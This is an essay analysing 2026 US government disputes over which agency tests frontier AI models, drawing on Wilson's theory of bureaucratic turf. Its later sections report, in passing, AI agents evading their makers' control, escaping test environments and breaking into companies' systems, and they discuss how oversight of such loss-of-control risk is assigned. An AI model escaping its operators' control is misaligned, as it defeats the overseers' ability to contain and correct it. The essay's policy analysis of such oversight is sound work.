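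Lutnick gained from the order, whoever thought of it. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), he had been out of favour, partly because he didn't have a firm grasp of his own department's jurisdiction, and the confrontation with Anthropic restored his influence. The same article describes a quarrel between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross had been too slow. This resembles the turf fights in Wilson's book, but the two men were competing for a leading part in the president's response. Bessent and Lutnick may have been acting more for themselves than for the career staff of their departments.

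The Pentagon's designation was more clearly a department's choice, at least to begin with. Hegseth wrote the contract rule, set the deadline and made the threat. Trump's directive came afterwards and extended the ban to the whole government. But the department's career staff probably hadn't wanted any of this. Its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and until March the department hadn't recorded any supply-chain risk from the company. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation came from Michael, a political appointee, and Judge Lin found that it followed two of the three actions it was supposed to support.

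After Judge Lin suspended the president's ban, other departments made their own decisions about Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September, within a day of each other, Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune" and Michael said that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude in May and again in July. The Department of Energy first bought Claude in 2024, and its senior technology official said that "everybody wants" it.

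## The 2026 contest over who tests frontier models

Wilson's rules predict that agencies will fight over the risk of cyberattack, as they did in the spring of 2026. Officials argued for about two months over who should test new models before release, a job CAISI was already doing.

### Alarm over Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its 7 April announcement of the Mythos model, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft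 and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

Officials had known about the model since February, according to The Daily Beast, but by April they were worried about what it could do to critical infrastructure. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure they were preparing defences (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). The meeting was ordinary Treasury work, but it brought Bessent into a dispute that soon covered much more than banks.

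ONCD, the White House office that Cairncross ran, held two meetings with technology companies and their trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of any AI used by federal, state or local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said the plan predated the alarm over Mythos. The plan was also narrower than what followed, because it covered only the models that governments use, not every powerful model a company might release.

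CAISI already had a claim to the wider job. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given it the lead role in assessing AI models that bear on national security (Insurance Journal, 2026). But no statute established CAISI, so its claim depended on the president. It also lacked stable leadership. Its new director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who lost the post after four days.

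### An announcement that lasted three days

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It had also renegotiated similar 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's policy. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them. The agreements also allowed classified testing, and experts from other agencies could take part through a task force that CAISI convened.

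The announcement described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI, a role it credited to Lutnick. In Wilson's terms, CAISI was claiming turf while other officials were planning to give some of the testing to someone else.

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would require new models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). This alarmed the industry, which had expected Trump to leave it alone. Within hours the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

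On Friday 8 May CAISI took its announcement down. Its staff were told to remove the page but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Gold's sources later said that the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump was about to sign. The agreements stayed in force, so the White House had stopped only CAISI's public claim to the job.

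### Civilian testers or intelligence agencies

The dispute became public a few days later. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration split over whether intelligence agencies should have a larger part in evaluating models. One source called it a "knife fight". Commerce officials opposed ONCD's proposal for a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.

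Commerce's main argument was that companies would stop volunteering their models for testing if intelligence agencies ran the tests. Its officials also thought that other countries would come to see safety testing as a weapon. The argument is plausible. A company that hands over a model without its safeguards has to trust the recipients, and some NSA employees' job is to break into foreign networks. A company with customers in Europe or Asia might also prefer to tell them that a standards institute had examined its product. By May all five leading American developers had agreements with CAISI.

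But those agreements don't show that the companies would have refused anyone else. Anthropic had supplied American intelligence agencies since 2024, and all five companies had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Commerce's reputation as the friendly civilian department also suffered in June, when Lutnick's licensing order took two of Anthropic's models offline. After that, a developer might reasonably ask whether CAISI's test findings could reach the department's export licensing office.

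CAISI's defenders also argued that it had already built a system for evaluating models and hired specialists with advanced degrees, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a reposted article that quotes the Post at length. Some people told Gold that no other agency had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing.

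Security officials argued that to judge whether a model is dangerous in a hacker's hands, a tester needs to know how the best foreign hackers work and which American systems they could reach. Much of that knowledge is secret and belongs to the intelligence agencies. A detailed test result may be dangerous too, since it can show what the model is good at attacking. Some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere also wanted testing to be mandatory, which would have removed Commerce's worry about companies' cooperation.

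Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought ONCD's proposal made a lot of sense, but he didn't want intelligence agencies to be responsible for all the testing. Companies also worry that their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which are outside the NSA's field. His compromise, to use intelligence expertise wherever it exists and leave the wider assessment to other bodies, seems right. It was also close to what CAISI's agreements already allowed. The security officials had a strong case for involving NSA experts, but a weaker one for building a new centre around them.

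The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was also an odd choice of host. It was in its own long turf dispute with the CIA, which had stopped contributing to some of its assessments, according to The Daily Herald's *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*. Officials at the office would have had to persuade the NSA to lend its hackers to the new centre while they couldn't rely on the CIA for reports.

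The choice of agency was hard to separate from how strict the testing would be. The Post pointed out that Commerce under Trump had favoured industry and that moving the tests to intelligence agencies could bring closer scrutiny of new models. A Commerce official might therefore have opposed the move to defend the department's turf, or because they thought heavy testing would help China catch up.

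Others wanted little testing by anybody. The best known was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI until March. He argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary review would eventually become compulsory. Semafor places officials of the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff on the same side. They had some grounds for worrying about delay. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who points to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. It was unclear whether CAISI could have kept up with that pace.

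### The order that Trump didn't sign

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he didn't like certain aspects of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

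Sacks had spoken to Trump beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to him, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), although PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing him to drop the order. OpenAI had supported the order, as had the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, who had written to Trump asking for more oversight than it contained.

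Someone then leaked the draft, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the tests, and all three kept that role in the order that Trump signed twelve days later. The draft did not include the intelligence centre that ONCD had proposed. It also did not give CAISI a formal mandate, although The Next Web said it did.

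The main change to the section on testing cut the time that companies would give the government with a new model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Sacks dropped his opposition after that, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). In the list of officials to consult, the drafters also replaced the director of NIST with "the Secretary of Commerce, through the Director" of NIST. This gave Lutnick a formal place in the process but no additional power over it.

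The comparison suggests that the agencies' quarrel did not sink the May order. The drafters had settled the division of work by 21 May, largely against Commerce, and the last-minute objections were to regulation itself. One exception was the Treasury's job of running a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury kept that job, although an industry source told Axios that it wasn't clear what expertise the Treasury had in this, since CISA and NIST usually did such work.

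### Who tests, who decides and what they test for

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave three department heads 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for testing and comparing models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit their models.

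| Task | Who must do it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Create the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework | The secretaries of the Treasury, of Defense (through the NSA's director) and of Homeland Security (through CISA's director) | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the secretary of commerce (through NIST's director) |
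| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director, and other Defense officials as appropriate |

Commerce therefore has a right to be heard about how the tests work, but not about which models they cover. Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, the Department of Energy or the Director of National Intelligence, though it tells the three departments to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". The Treasury secretary is named first among those who must build the process, but isn't among those the NSA's director must consult when using it.

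Many summaries confuse these roles. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies that must develop the benchmarks, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) gives the same task to NIST and the White House science office. NIST and the science office are only consulted. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly leaves the Treasury off its list for the benchmarking.

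The order is unclear about the NSA director's role. It directs the three departments to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, then states that the director shall make "such a determination". This could mean that the director sets the general threshold or that he decides whether a particular model has reached it. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) assigns the determination to the director, as do most other readings. In practice the difference is small, because whoever sets a secret threshold has considerable control over which models cross it.

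The benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". If a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus but was no better at hacking than earlier models, it would not be a covered frontier model under the order, and nobody would have a duty to examine it. Section 3 also does not assign anyone to test whether a model can help make chemical weapons, reveal nuclear secrets or escape its operators' control. CAISI could still examine these risks under its own agreements, and Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days later, covers the control of AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. But for models on general sale, the order addresses only one of the six risks in the earlier table and part of another, infrastructure failure, which it covers only when hackers cause it.

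A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, and the public release may come much later. The government also helps choose the partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, warned that this would let officials pick winners and losers, because companies outside the group would learn of flaws in their own software later than their rivals.

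Section 3 does not let the government stop a release, and one clause bars reading it to create compulsory licensing. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the testers and the developer still disagreed. Under the order, the developer could go ahead with the release. But ten days after the signing, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed that officials had other ways to stop one.

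### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

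Gold's sources described a stricter instruction. They said that after the May announcement came down, CAISI had to stop communicating with the public and stay away even from meetings with other agencies. Any ban on meetings either didn't last or had exceptions, because by mid-June Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington and his staff were working with the NSA on Anthropic's suspended models.

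A pause was defensible because a public report that a model is good at a certain kind of attack may help attackers, and two offices publishing different verdicts on one model would cause confusion. But not all of CAISI's reports raised these concerns. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, pointed out that CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compared them with American models and warned businesses about their security flaws. Those evaluations did not have to be kept secret to protect an American company's unreleased product.

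Budd made this point in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that it work alongside CAISI. He also asked that CAISI be free to publish as far as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on open results. Openness is the best argument for civilian testing, and it holds whether or not companies are nervous about spies. Publishing a test lets people without security clearances find its mistakes. The letter had no visible effect, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

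By then the opponents of testing were also objecting to restrictions on releases. In June the administration suspended Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. At the end of the month Sacks wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to choose a strategy that favoured innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). He had accepted a voluntary review of 30 days, but within four weeks officials were restricting releases without waiting for it.

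### A tiny budget and a large quarrel

CAISI's small budget is the best evidence for Wilson in this dispute. The money hardly affects the Commerce Department's finances, and the NSA's leaders would scarcely notice it. If officials ranked tasks by how much they add to a budget, few would have fought for this one. Commerce officials did, as Wilson's second rule predicts when another organisation tries to take over an agency's task.

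But officials may have been fighting over future budgets rather than the current one. ONCD had proposed a large centre, and after Mythos it was clear that the government would do more testing. The growth hypothesis could therefore explain the fight as competition for a programme that might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in a few years. Testing was also CAISI's core task, and both views predict a fight over a core task. The low budget supports Wilson's claim slightly. The support would be much stronger if Commerce had turned down a bigger budget to keep CAISI independent, but nobody offered it that choice.

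Wilson's advice to be wary of joint ventures fits this case less well. Section 3 makes three departments jointly responsible for one process, and none of their leaders is known to have tried to get out of it. CAISI had also invited other agencies into its evaluations before anyone forced it to. A defender of Wilson could answer that Trump ordered the sharing, that CAISI ran its own task force, and that the NSA's director makes the most important decision alone. These are fair points, but they also show how easily cooperation can be explained away in Wilson's favor.

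The Treasury is a harder case. Its job included protecting banks but not finding and fixing flaws in everybody's software, and under the order it shares that work with the NSA, CISA and ONCD. Wilson expects executives to avoid tasks that are both unfamiliar and shared. The growth hypothesis doesn't explain the Treasury's role either, because the order came with no new money and the Treasury had made no specific request for any in its 2027 budget. CISA would have been the obvious home for the clearinghouse, but it had lost staff and had no Senate-confirmed director, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million. Bessent may have taken the job because he thought the danger was real and nobody else was fit to deal with it, or because he liked being at the centre of events. Neither motive involves protecting the Treasury's sense of its own mission.

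A rival explanation for the whole dispute is that officials followed their own opinions about AI, and their agencies' interests mattered much less. The clearest example is the National Economic Council. Hassett, its director, suggested testing AI models like drugs, while some of his own officials were among those who wanted hardly any testing. They had the same turf to defend, so turf can't explain why they disagreed. Bessent ran an economic department but sided with the security officials. One government official told Axios that the collapse of the May order might come down to "egos in general".

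ONCD's conduct is also difficult to explain by the interests of the office. In April its staff were discussing tests led by the Pentagon, and in May they proposed a centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The order they helped to carry out in June relied on the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. ONCD would not have run the tests under any of these plans. An office that wanted to grow would have asked for the centre, and one that wanted a task of its own would have asked for at least part of it. All three plans gave security agencies a larger role, as one would expect from people who believed that hacking was the main danger. Cairncross did gain influence by having others do the work, since the NSA's director has to consult him and CAISI had to obey him. But he gained it as a coordinator with no programme to defend, and Wilson's rules are about executives who have one.

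Opinions and interests are easier to tell apart among career staff, who stay when the appointees leave, but the press reports contain very little about them. Most of the named participants are political appointees, and most of the quotations come from anonymous people on one side of the dispute. Wilson's theory should best explain the behaviour of CAISI's career testers, because their whole job was at stake, but they had orders not to talk.

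## White House control and the case for a new agency

While CAISI's testers kept quiet, officials elsewhere built the testing process that Executive Order 14409 had called for. On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House said this voluntary framework was final. It didn't release the document or the measures testers would use, or say when companies would start, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, points out that the tests of models' hacking abilities came a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

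The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a developer could still share a new model with a foreign government. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but a company that remembers Lutnick's letter to Anthropic may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

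There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could prepare a model for them. But the government could say which agency does what without revealing the questions. Because it hasn't, outsiders have to piece together the division of work from press reports that don't quite agree.

### Commerce's reviews and the NSA's request

The reviews took place within the Commerce Department, and by early October they had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. This is surprising, because the order gave Commerce only a right to be consulted. The most likely explanation is that CAISI had agreements with the developers and staff who had already done dozens of evaluations, while the three departments in charge would have needed time to assemble their own.

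The NSA wanted a large part too. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency was seeking "access to all the models" on the market. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he connected the talks with the voluntary testing, in which the agency had a key role. He wouldn't name the companies or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model.

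Kosiba's request covered more than testing. Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, explains that access could mean using a model on its developer's computers, running a copy on the government's, or using one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba also said the pace of improvement was pushing the NSA to acquire and field AI faster. The agency is therefore a customer for the models it helps to judge. Its request is weak evidence for or against Wilson's claim, because hacking is core work for the agency and an official who wanted growth would have asked for the same thing.

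By December the NSA's role looked larger than announced. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei doesn't name. Perhaps Commerce's staff deal with the companies and run most of the tests, while the NSA makes the final decisions on hacking. That would fit both reports and the wording of the order, but no public document confirms it.

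### Broken codes and escaped agents

The NSA's response to a problem with encryption is better evidence than Kosiba's request. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and Commerce's testers that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break the codes protecting the internet. The companies hadn't broken the codes, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. At the start of December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption, though not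 in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

Making and breaking codes is the NSA's oldest work. Officials acted early on a danger that clearly fell within that work, and they cooperated with Commerce's testers and three rival companies for months without a leak.

The government treated escaped AI agents very differently. After alarming reports that AI systems had evaded their makers' control, Trump asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. The resulting one-page accord has no penalties or timetable. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

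This is roughly what Wilson's rules predicted for loss of control, the risk that no large agency regards as its own, but there are other explanations. A weakness in a code is easier to demonstrate and fix than a model's tendency to escape. The administration also generally preferred cooperation to regulation, as Vice President JD Vance made clear when it presented the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

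One agency outside the four departments did investigate the escapes. Stan reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit research group, over agents that had got out of their test environments. Investigating companies is the commission staff's regular work, so they could handle this new danger as they would any other case. They can find out whether a company misbehaved, but it isn't their job to test the next model before its release.

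### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kratsios, his science adviser, had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

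Some accounts conflate this order with the task force that followed it. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a few days later on Truth Social. Stan points out that it had no budget or statutory authority, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Ferguson; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, although Commerce was managing the reviews. The force has 120 days to do its work, so its deadline would fall around the beginning of February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement.

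Clayton's appointment strengthened his office's position in AI policy. In May Commerce had resisted a plan to put a testing centre in the office, and the June order gave it no part in designing the tests. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the job Clayton took on in October as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies.

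By Wilson's rules, an intelligence director should be wary of this job, because it is far from intelligence work, he shares it with three other leaders, and it puts him between companies that want freedom and a public that wants protection. Clayton took it, but officials rarely refuse a president's request, and he had once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so regulating companies was more familiar to him than to his office. He probably had no part in the spring campaign to put the testing centre in that office, since his Senate confirmation hearing was only in July.

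The force's members disagree about the merits of oversight as well as about their agencies' jurisdiction. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael, like David Sacks, worried that it would slow development or reduce competition. If the members reach a weak compromise in February, their disagreement about the merits will explain it at least as well as their agencies' interests do.

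### CAISSI moves towards the president

In October the White House planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials out of Commerce and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays two explanations from The Information, a technology news site. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him.

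If the Commerce official is right, Lutnick offered to share CAISI around April, shortly before his department fought ONCD over the intelligence centre. The offer doesn't fit Wilson's account of how executives treat their turf, unless Lutnick thought sharing control was the only way to keep the testers in his department. The official also had an obvious reason to describe a loss as a generous offer.

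By early November CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. Chris Fall had resigned as the centre's director after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its reports.

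Some people think, with some reason, that the move will help CAISSI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's work depends on the president's favour, and its testers could do more good if the people who decide on releases heard from them directly. Officials at other agencies might also hesitate to take work away from a centre that reports to the White House.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no written instruction for Congress or a court to examine. The risk is greatest when test results are unwelcome, for instance when they show that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Outsiders can't check whether findings have been changed while the reports stay unpublished.

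So far the critics have the better evidence. The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November, so its closeness to the president had brought little visible benefit. Its influence inside the White House may have grown, but the people who would know haven't said so publicly.

Wilson never denied that a president could overrule agency heads, so none of this refutes him, though it limits how useful his claim is for predicting results. Commerce officials defended CAISI's work in May, but by the autumn the White House was taking control of the centre.

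The two views of the move describe an exchange of control for money and influence, a choice that could test Wilson's claim. CAISSI's staff should have welcomed the new arrangement if they mainly wanted growth, and resisted it if they mainly wanted autonomy. The centre has lost people, but no one has established why they left. It also had no head of its own to fight for it, which weakens an agency's defence of its turf whether or not anyone intends it. The acting director has the rest of NIST to protect as well, and might reasonably give up some of CAISSI's independence to keep the White House away from the larger institute.

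### Four ways to assign the job

The task force could recommend concentrating the work in one agency, dividing it by sector, or leaving the White House to coordinate it. Congress could also create a new agency. How well each remedy would work depends partly on whether Wilson is right.

| Remedy | If officials mainly want autonomy | If officials mainly want growth |
|---|---|---|
| One lead agency | It tests well for risks near its core work and neglects the others | It takes on every risk and asks for money for each |
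| Division by sector | Agencies accept the boundaries and defend them | Agencies keep trying to push their boundaries outward |
| White House coordination | Agencies attend the meetings and change little | Agencies cooperate if the White House controls new money |
| A new agency | Its staff want the job, but older agencies resist it | There is little need for one, since an existing agency will do the job for enough money |

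The NSA is the obvious choice for a single lead agency. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models, though some of Gold's sources said much the same of CAISI in August. The NSA would probably be very good at testing models for hacking. But its staff don't make their careers by studying dangerous biological viruses or deceptive AI systems, and if Wilson is right, the NSA would neglect those tests much as OSHA neglected workplace disease.

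A lead agency also has nobody to correct it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, while government agencies keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models.

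NSA officials might accept these assessors, because a research centre that only gives advice can't take the task away from them. Busuioc found that border guards cooperated with Frontex for much the same reason. The proposal would take some time and money, which the Federation of American Scientists considers manageable. A more serious weakness is that the assessors would be independent of the companies but not of the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA and pays for much of the assessors' work.

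Kupor suggested that the task force might divide regulation among agencies, but told Curi it was too early to know. He planned to begin by consulting people in energy, manufacturing, security and finance. Wilson's executives would probably prefer this division to the other three remedies, because each agency would keep the industry its staff already understood. Bank examiners, for example, could check how a bank uses AI without becoming experts on power stations.

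Dividing the work by sector makes much more sense for supervising how companies use AI than for testing models before release, because a new model doesn't yet belong to a sector. The same model may go to banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day, so either one agency tests it for all of them or several agencies repeat much of the same test. The Army and the Air Force had a similar problem after they divided aircraft by type and both kept attacking the same targets. A division by sector would also still leave no agency responsible for loss of control.

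White House coordination, the present arrangement, has had some success. Officials resolved the suspension of Anthropic's models in under three weeks and handled the encryption problem discreetly for months. Both matters were urgent and involved few companies. Clayton has the president's backing, as James Byrnes did in the Second World War, but unlike Byrnes he also oversees the NSA, which has a large stake in the outcome. His force is temporary, and the FBI and ATF returned to their old habits once senior officials lost interest in their explosives work.

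Another option is to leave more of the work to the companies. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may let them create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, but a government commission supervises it. If AI companies had one, officials would still have to decide which agency supervised it.

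The idea of a new agency comes from davekasten's reading of Wilson. He used to think that a government facing a new threat should move fast and use the agencies it had. Wilson's cases made him less sure, because officials who dislike a mission may fight it even when offered an unlimited budget. He counts preparing for "possible future threats from superintelligent computer programs" among the jobs that may not suit any existing agency. He suggests that the government should perhaps first "stand up more new agencies that want those jobs". His models are two Second World War organisations, the OSS and Britain's Special Operations Executive, a sabotage service, though he admits that they made plenty of mistakes.

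The CIA's early history supports the case for a new agency, since its officers soon came to regard covert operations as their real work. But the case assumes that existing agencies don't want the job, and in 2026 several wanted to test AI models for hacking ability. It is stronger for loss of control, which no large agency has tried to take on. This remedy also depends more on Wilson's claim than the others do. If officials mainly want their agencies to grow, Congress could pay the NSA or the Department of Energy to study loss of control, though nobody has tried that yet.

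CAISI was already something like the agency that davekasten wants. It was new and small, and its only job was testing models. But wanting that job evidently wasn't enough to protect it. It lost its public voice and much of its independence because it had no statute of its own, little money, and a director whom the White House could easily replace.

Delay is the objection that davekasten takes most seriously. He expects Congress to resist creating an agency at least as stubbornly as existing agencies would resist a new mission, and he says he doesn't know how to change this. The best-known bill on testing would give the work to the Department of Energy, and it hasn't advanced since its introduction. Congress can act faster after a disaster. It created the Department of Homeland Security little more than a year after the attacks of September 2001, but even a year is a long time when companies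 release new models every few weeks.

Cost is a weaker objection. According to ABC News, Britain spends about eight times what CAISSI receives. Matching that would take roughly $80 million a year, which is very little by federal standards. Hiring would be harder. A new agency would need experts on AI, viruses and nuclear weapons, many with security clearances. It would have to hire some of them away from the NSA, the national laboratories and CAISSI, which would leave those organizations less able to help it.

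A new agency would also create overlaps. The NSA would still defend military networks and the Energy Department would still guard nuclear secrets, so both would keep examining AI models for their own purposes. The new agency would need their secret knowledge, and their officials would have good reason to withhold it from a competitor. Neither of davekasten's wartime precedents lasted long enough to show how such an agency manages in peacetime, since Truman abolished the OSS within weeks of Japan's surrender and the British government closed its own service a few months later.

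Congress could avoid some of these problems by establishing CAISI in statute and giving it more money and an explicit right to publish. The centre's staff presumably still want the job, and they already have agreements with the main developers. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The National Archives is a precedent, though its staff waited more than thirty years for Congress to act.
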